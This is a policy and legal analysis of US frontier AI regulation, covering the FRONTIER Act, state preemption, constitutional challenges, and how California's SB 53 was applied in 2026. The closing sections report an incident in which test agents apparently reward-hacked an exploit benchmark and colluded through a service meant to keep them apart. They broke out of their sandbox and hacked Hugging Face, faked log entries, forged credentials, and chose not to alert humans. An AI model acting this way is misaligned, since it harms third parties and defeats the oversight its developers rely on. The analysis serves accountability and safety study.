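OpenAI had published a similar idea two days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it wanted federal rules instead of state ones. It could now point to state laws that it was willing to have applied nationally.

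The draft drew criticism from several sides. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats disagreed about whether to compromise with Republicans or hold out for much broader regulation, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its preemption and somewhat strengthening federal powers.

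### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the frontier provisions and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Scott Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said the new bill would avoid "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

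Much of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) follows the state laws. It repeats New York's incident-reporting deadline and registration system, but adds powers that neither state has.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
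| Unredacted safety documents | Company keeps them | Company keeps them | Company sends them to the Commerce Department |
| Outside checks | Not required | Not required | Reports at least every six months on "very large" developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine for breaking transparency rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
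| Who can sue for fines | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in |

If a company published a required report 30 days late and a court counted this as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million under SB 53 and about $30 million under the federal bill, which imposes fines for each day.

The outside checks would also go further than the audits California's legislature removed from SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organization would judge both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, so a company could not pass by promising very little. The organization would have access to staff and unredacted records, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of each report.

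Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. The order would normally extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The penalty for breaking it could be $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

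In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. SB 53 could arguably survive because California enacted it earlier, so its obligations would not be "new". But the sponsors promise a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, which would be hard to achieve if both states kept enforcing their own rules.

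The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said that the narrower preemption left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, and that this had won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had objected to the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the audits could take years to set up. (Roll Call's September article reported a three-year limit, which matches the June draft.) The group also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

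The objection about timing is sound. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the state duties ended on the first day, a developer could have a serious incident during those months with no regulator ready to receive the report. The developer would still have to warn law enforcement of an imminent danger to life. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal system was running.

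### Congress after the midterm elections

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care and the blocking power resemble provisions that California gave up after SB 1047 and New York gave up in its chapter amendment. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear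 whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in their contest for Senate leader. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and proposing a select committee. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own. Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and developer liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The caucus wanted guardrails quickly but was still debating how to get them, according to the Associated Press'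 *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

With the new majority, Congress is unlikely to pass a bill that only removes state protections. A strict federal law would also be difficult to pass, because Trump can veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard. A compromise would probably have to combine preemption, which Republicans and the industry want, with outside evaluations, which Democrats want. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two.

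### The constitutional arguments

No court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Opponents could make three main arguments.

Preemption is the weakest of these arguments for now. A federal law can preempt a state law expressly, by occupying the whole field, or by conflicting with it, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety that could preempt the state laws in any of these ways. The argument would become strong if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act.

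Another argument relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. Discrimination would be hard to show because California and New York apply the same duties to developers wherever they are based. A developer could still argue that one state's rules affect its business across the country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. Publishing a safety plan is also much less expensive than rebuilding barns. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have been more vulnerable to a Commerce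 Clause challenge, because a developer might have had to withdraw a model everywhere.

The First Amendment argument is the most serious one against SB 53. A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of this when the required statement is factual, uncontroversial and related to the company's products, as with ingredient labels, but they are stricter when the state demands an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two state laws on such grounds. One made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, and the other made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

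A developer could liken SB 53's risk assessments to the second law, since the size of catastrophic risks is also controversial. California could reply that those cases involved judgments about other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets companies choose their own risk thresholds and describe their own practices. Its incident reports look safest from legal challenge, because they state facts and go to the government in confidence. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" may burden developers somewhat more, but the two California rulings don't bind federal courts in New York, which is in a different circuit.

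The most similar court case is xAI's suit against AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. The ruling is encouraging for California but does not settle the case. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

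The Constitution also limits what Congress can do to the states. Hung (2026) examines the failed moratorium under the Tenth Amendment and the rule against commandeering, which prevents Congress from giving orders to state governments. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) to strike down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. A federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties, by giving them duties or rights. The FRONTIER Act plainly does so. The moratorium mostly restricted what states could enforce, though its defenders could have described it as giving companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, similar to the right Congress gave airlines in 1978.

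### One national rule or state experiments

The case for a national rule is strongest for the development of models, rather than their use. A state can regulate how its hospitals or employers use AI with limited effects elsewhere. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training in practice regulates it for everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made this argument against SB 1047 and urged Congress to preempt such bills. Without preemption, Californians would set policy for people who cannot vote in California. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts that a state emergency office lacks.

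The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker because California's and New York's rules are easy to reconcile. The burden of compliance would grow if many states adopted different audits, thresholds or safety standards, and Illinois has already moved toward this.

Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has had years to act. CSIS describes states as "laboratories of democracy" whose bills could provide a blueprint for federal law, and the FRONTIER Act is an example, since it borrows heavily from New York. Hung favors cooperative federalism, in which national rules leave room for local experiments. But the laboratory comparison is limited, because California and New York now place nearly the same duties on developers and so are not testing very different ideas. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals failed and that the modest ones that passed mirrored what companies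 were already doing.

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter essay, proposes that Congress impose transparency duties on frontier developers and leave harm to ordinary negligence law, which state courts mostly apply. State courts would therefore keep an important role even under a national standard. Congress could also set a minimum and let states go further, as it has done in many areas of environmental law. Developers would then lose the uniformity they want, but a weak federal law would do less damage. In the tobacco example from the California working group's report, weak federal warning rules overrode stronger state ones, which is a good reason to judge any preemption bill by the strength of its own rules.

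### Election spending against Alex Bores

The dispute also became part of a congressional race in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was seeking the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, made him its first target that November. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, four months before the primary, the group had spent more than $1 million against him. Its advertisements attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir, citing the company's work for immigration authorities, a subject more likely to sway Democratic primary voters than AI regulation.

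On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, and an affiliated super PAC spent about $450,000 to support Bores. By February, Leading the Future had spent more against him than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation of the law he sponsored. The article on the defense bill cited a *Forbes* estimate of $150 million for the wider lobbying fight over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation was among the main groups defending those laws.

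## SB 53 in force, January to June 2026

On January 1, 2026, SB 53 made large frontier developers' safety frameworks enforceable. Shortly before that date, Anthropic published a framework written for the law, and OpenAI published one on May 28. In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own policy required. OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the policy. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

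### Which companies the law covers in practice

California has no public list of covered developers, and outside estimates differ. Brookings put the number at about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The United States Studies Centre counted three models above the compute threshold, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. In January, the Institute for Law & AI could confirm only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information.

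Some of the disagreement comes from a mistake by Brookings. By Epoch AI's count, a handful of models had probably passed the threshold by June 2025, but Brookings also wrote that no existing model met it and placed it "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which would mean the law covered hardly anyone. Brookings' number of companies may still be about right.

Revenue is the easier test to apply. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, far above the $500 million threshold. Compute is harder because developers seldom disclose it. Outsiders have to estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data. If an estimate of 8 × 10^25 operations could be wrong by a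 factor of two in either direction, the true figure would lie between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, so the model might or might not be a frontier model. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders know even less about.

Companies sometimes identify themselves as covered by SB 53. Anthropic was missing from the institute's list, but it published a framework to comply with the law and described itself as the kind of developer the law should cover. A company that disclosed neither its compute nor a framework would be much harder to identify. Coverage was still unsettled in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the choices California faced in implementing the law.

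### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes the company's approach to safeguards. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document and said the policy would reflect best practice even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

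In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its voluntary policy that dropped the central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 did not prevent this change because Anthropic had kept the voluntary policy outside the law's scope. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained the decision to drop the promise in public.

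Karnofsky's explanation is also an argument against firm promises. As Gallagher recounts it, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but if he is right about the pressure, a law that enforces strict promises could make companies' risk assessments less honest. Outside evaluators with no stake in the release would reduce that danger, but SB 53 does not require them.

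Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral judge. But OpenAI's later document has much the same structure.

### How the frameworks differ

xAI and Google had published frameworks before SB 53 applied. xAI's, from August 2025, contained an unusually precise limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar release by a covered developer in 2026 would have given the Attorney General a fairly simple case. A precise limit also gives a company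 something to aim just below. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent.

Google promises in its framework, which is more loosely worded, to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on 3.1 Pro, which contradicts Google's account. If so, it would be unclear whether Google had complied with SB 53, which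 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that most company frameworks cover similar risks and use similar methods, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often models are tested, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some companies commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others commit only to pausing development. The report compared these features but did not score them. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks in December 2025, before OpenAI had written one specifically for SB 53.

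### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which used hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied the classification as a precaution.

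The framework required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model, Fortune (2026) reported that day. To guard against misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions.

The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself. These apply to large-scale use inside the company and should catch a model that deceives staff, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI had begun monitoring its models' internal use five months earlier, but not in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

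OpenAI then argued that it did not have to meet that standard. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might seem to require these safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models with that rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

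*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project rejected this defense. The group argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

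Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also found the wording clear, but his stronger argument works even on OpenAI's reading. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, he pointed out that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. By the same reasoning, he argued, OpenAI should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on its experts' judgment and on substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

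Other evidence in the system card supports Mowshowitz. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had not defined precisely, harder to rule out, though it does not prove it. The evidence on whether the model would misbehave was more reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found little covert deception, though it also found that the model was better at sabotage than any it had tested before.

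### From a disputed sentence to a legal question

Before 2026, this would have been a dispute about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer breaks its own framework, so a court might have to decide what the disputed wording meant. The law has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. OpenAI could ask a judge to apply its intended meaning. The state could answer that the public had only the published words to rely on, and that courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Although a framework is not a contract, the same reasoning fits because OpenAI could have chosen clearer words.

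OpenAI's note could also count as a change to the framework rather than an explanation of it. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it. If a company could redefine a safeguard in a note on release day and apply the new definition to that release, the duty to comply with the framework would have little force.

A judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The state would normally have to prove the violation, which would be hard because nobody has defined the threshold. The lack of a good test could therefore help OpenAI in court, even though it weakens the company's argument on safety grounds.

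Another possible claim was that OpenAI had misled the public. The system card's introduction said that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", while a later section described the shortfall in internal monitoring. SB 53 accepts good faith as a defense if the statement was also reasonable, and OpenAI could cite its own disclosure as evidence of good faith.

It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February. In the replies Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the policy meant, not whether SB 53 applied to it. If the policy was not binding, OpenAI needed to have published another framework by then, because the duty to publish one began on January 1.

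Nolan wrote that the company could face millions of dollars in fines. A court would have to find several violations for that, since the maximum fine for one is $1 million. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid such fines. He also noted that OpenAI was in trouble because it had made good commitments and had been honest about not meeting them. The allegation relied heavily on the company's own system card, and a vaguer one would have given the Midas Project much less evidence. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to write its own plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

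The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such confidentiality is normal for prosecutors, but it left other developers without guidance on how the state would interpret their frameworks. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported experts' doubts about whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

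### OpenAI's new framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI presents it as its framework under California law, and the document also summarizes the framework the company maintains under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI has kept its separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, so it now has separate legal and voluntary frameworks, as Anthropic does.

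The new framework divides cyberattack risk into three tiers. The second closely follows the definition of High that OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but the framework does not link that tier to any particular safeguard. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" until it has reduced them, but OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

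Loss of control also has three tiers. A model reaches the second if it can match an expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably avoid detection. OpenAI calls these tiers, except for the parts on AI improving itself, "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. The framework covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", where they might get around human oversight. Repeating the Midas Project's complaint under this document would require showing that OpenAI had wrongly judged a risk acceptable, which is much harder than showing that a required safeguard was missing.

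The document shows outsiders which text OpenAI considers binding in California. It also covers large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 does not, although OpenAI is still working out how to assess it. It treats the result of a single capability test as the minimum the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it, and that principle would have supported more caution about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

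### What OES receives and what the public can see

Developers and members of the public submit reports to Cal OES through the same confidential portal. Cal OES explains on the portal's web page what to submit but does not say there how many reports it has received.

The first official figures are due in 2027, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires OES to leave out of them anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. During the law's first six months, the public had no official figures showing whether any company had reported an incident. The public also could not see which companies had sent summaries of internal risk, or whether any had chosen a schedule longer than three months.

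This secrecy affects disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about the model's use inside OpenAI. If OpenAI assessed whether that use posed a catastrophic risk, OES may have information about the model's autonomy that the Midas Project and other developers can't see.

OES also needs staff who can judge these documents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, had joined the office by November 2026. *Trust but Verify* named the sorting of incident information as one of the main choices in implementing the law, and said California would need to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. In August, an OES official told legislators that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" under the reporting rule, according to Mission Local.

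## The OpenAI hacking incident of July 2026 and the reporting rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident clearly did not apply, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers. Whether it applied is much less clear, and evidence published later that month strengthened the case that it did.

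### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, where they could install software only through an internal service.

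Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records of about 1,300 agents. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

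The incident began with tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI's technical report says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that received such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through the internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

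On July 8, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and on July 11 they used them and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. About 700 agents took part. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers. They also read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in four days.

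OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The difference matters under SB 53 because fooling a developer's scorer is closer to deceiving the developer than stealing an answer key is.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many noted in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assignment. One went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack started, more than 90 percent soon joined. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

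### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on July 13. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

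On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity inside its own research systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the test that day and published its first account on July 21. The company did not learn that its own models were behind the attack until a week after it ended.

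There had been earlier signs. Agents in a training run used the same internal service to reach the internet by May 26, and around that time an internal team saw forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

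### What state officials said

Two Assembly committees held the August 10 hearing jointly. They had scheduled it before the news broke, as Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin remarks in the transcript (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director of OES's Homeland Security Division, said that the incident fell below the threshold. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident".

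That is true, but it does not answer the question. If criminals steal a payroll file from an AI company, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and there is no reason for SB 53 to cover it. At Hugging Face, the attacker was a frontier model that had escaped its developer's control, a danger named in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The spokesperson's explanation also omits deception, the only category that could have applied.

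The hearing's background paper left out the same category. It said developers must report incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and under that summary the Hugging Face attack could not count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had a broader concern: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

A court, not OES, would decide what the definition means if the Attorney General sued over a missing report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

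### The three categories that require harm

SB 53's incident reporting rule covers frontier models whether or not the public can use them. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) cites Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, as saying that most AI regulation does not cover models used only inside a company. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably large enough to count as a frontier model.

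Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control both count only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI lost control of the agents in the everyday sense, but the agents injured nobody, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they took any weights.

The remaining harm category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct closely fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited. Even if a smaller loss can qualify when the underlying risk was that large, someone would have to show that this attack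 could foreseeably have caused $1 billion in damage.

### The deception category

The fourth category requires no minimum level of harm. It applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, when the public knew little about how the agents had behaved, Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

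#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July it was uncertain whether the agents had been deceptive. Arnold and Llerena thought they might have been, since they got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might also have just used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent successfully faked some entries. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's, but very rarely about hiding from people. OpenAI refers to "deception attempts" but adds that none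 it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see.

It would be strange to read the law as excluding deception of a company's software, though OpenAI could argue that this is different from deceiving the company itself. Software does most of a developer's monitoring, because no human could watch tens of thousands of agents running at once. It also matters little that the attempts mostly failed, since the law refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques and does not require that they work.

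A better objection is that a test scorer is not one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", because it only measures what a model can do. An agent that fools it has cheated on a test without escaping supervision. But the agents also reasoned about how to fake routine health checks on OpenAI's systems, and forged credentials to gain administrator control of the internal service. If forging a credential counts as a deceptive technique, as it would in a case against a human hacker, the agents used deception to defeat a control.

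#### Was the test designed to elicit this?

SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only deception that the evaluation was designed to bring out, such as when a developer gives a model a chance to lie and watches what it does. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

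ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skill against assigned targets. Its instructions told agents to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met, and the later reports support that view. In its own account, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended.

#### Did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?

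This is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat, and that a hack with no injuries and little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties.

The August reports strengthened the case that this condition was met. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization, and warned other organizations to treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat. The three investigators found that the agents usually understood they were doing something wrong and carried on. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

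Some agents, however, held back. One refused to let another email a researcher for access to private data, and one avoided shutting down Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The research model had neither, and OpenAI has since restricted access to it.

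Another difficulty is that the manner of the deception must demonstrate the increased risk, but the most alarming part of this incident was the hacking. A few faked log entries would not have worried many people on their own. The state would do better to rely on the forged credentials, which helped the agents gain control of OpenAI's systems.

The later findings change the July analysis substantially. They largely settle that the agents used deception, and they leave the question of risk open but strengthen the case for a report. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published. OpenAI, however, had the agents' recorded reasoning and did not have to wait for anyone to publish. It could have filed a report by August 4, 15 days after it linked its models to the attack, and explained its doubts there. The report would have been confidential, and SB 53 has no penalty for reporting too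 much.

### The same facts under the dropped definitions

California and New York had both considered definitions that fit the incident better. The closest was in the July 8, 2025 version of SB 53. As summarized by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and deception of the developer without a separate test of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control, and quite possibly as deception. The September amendments removed both of these grounds for covering the attack.

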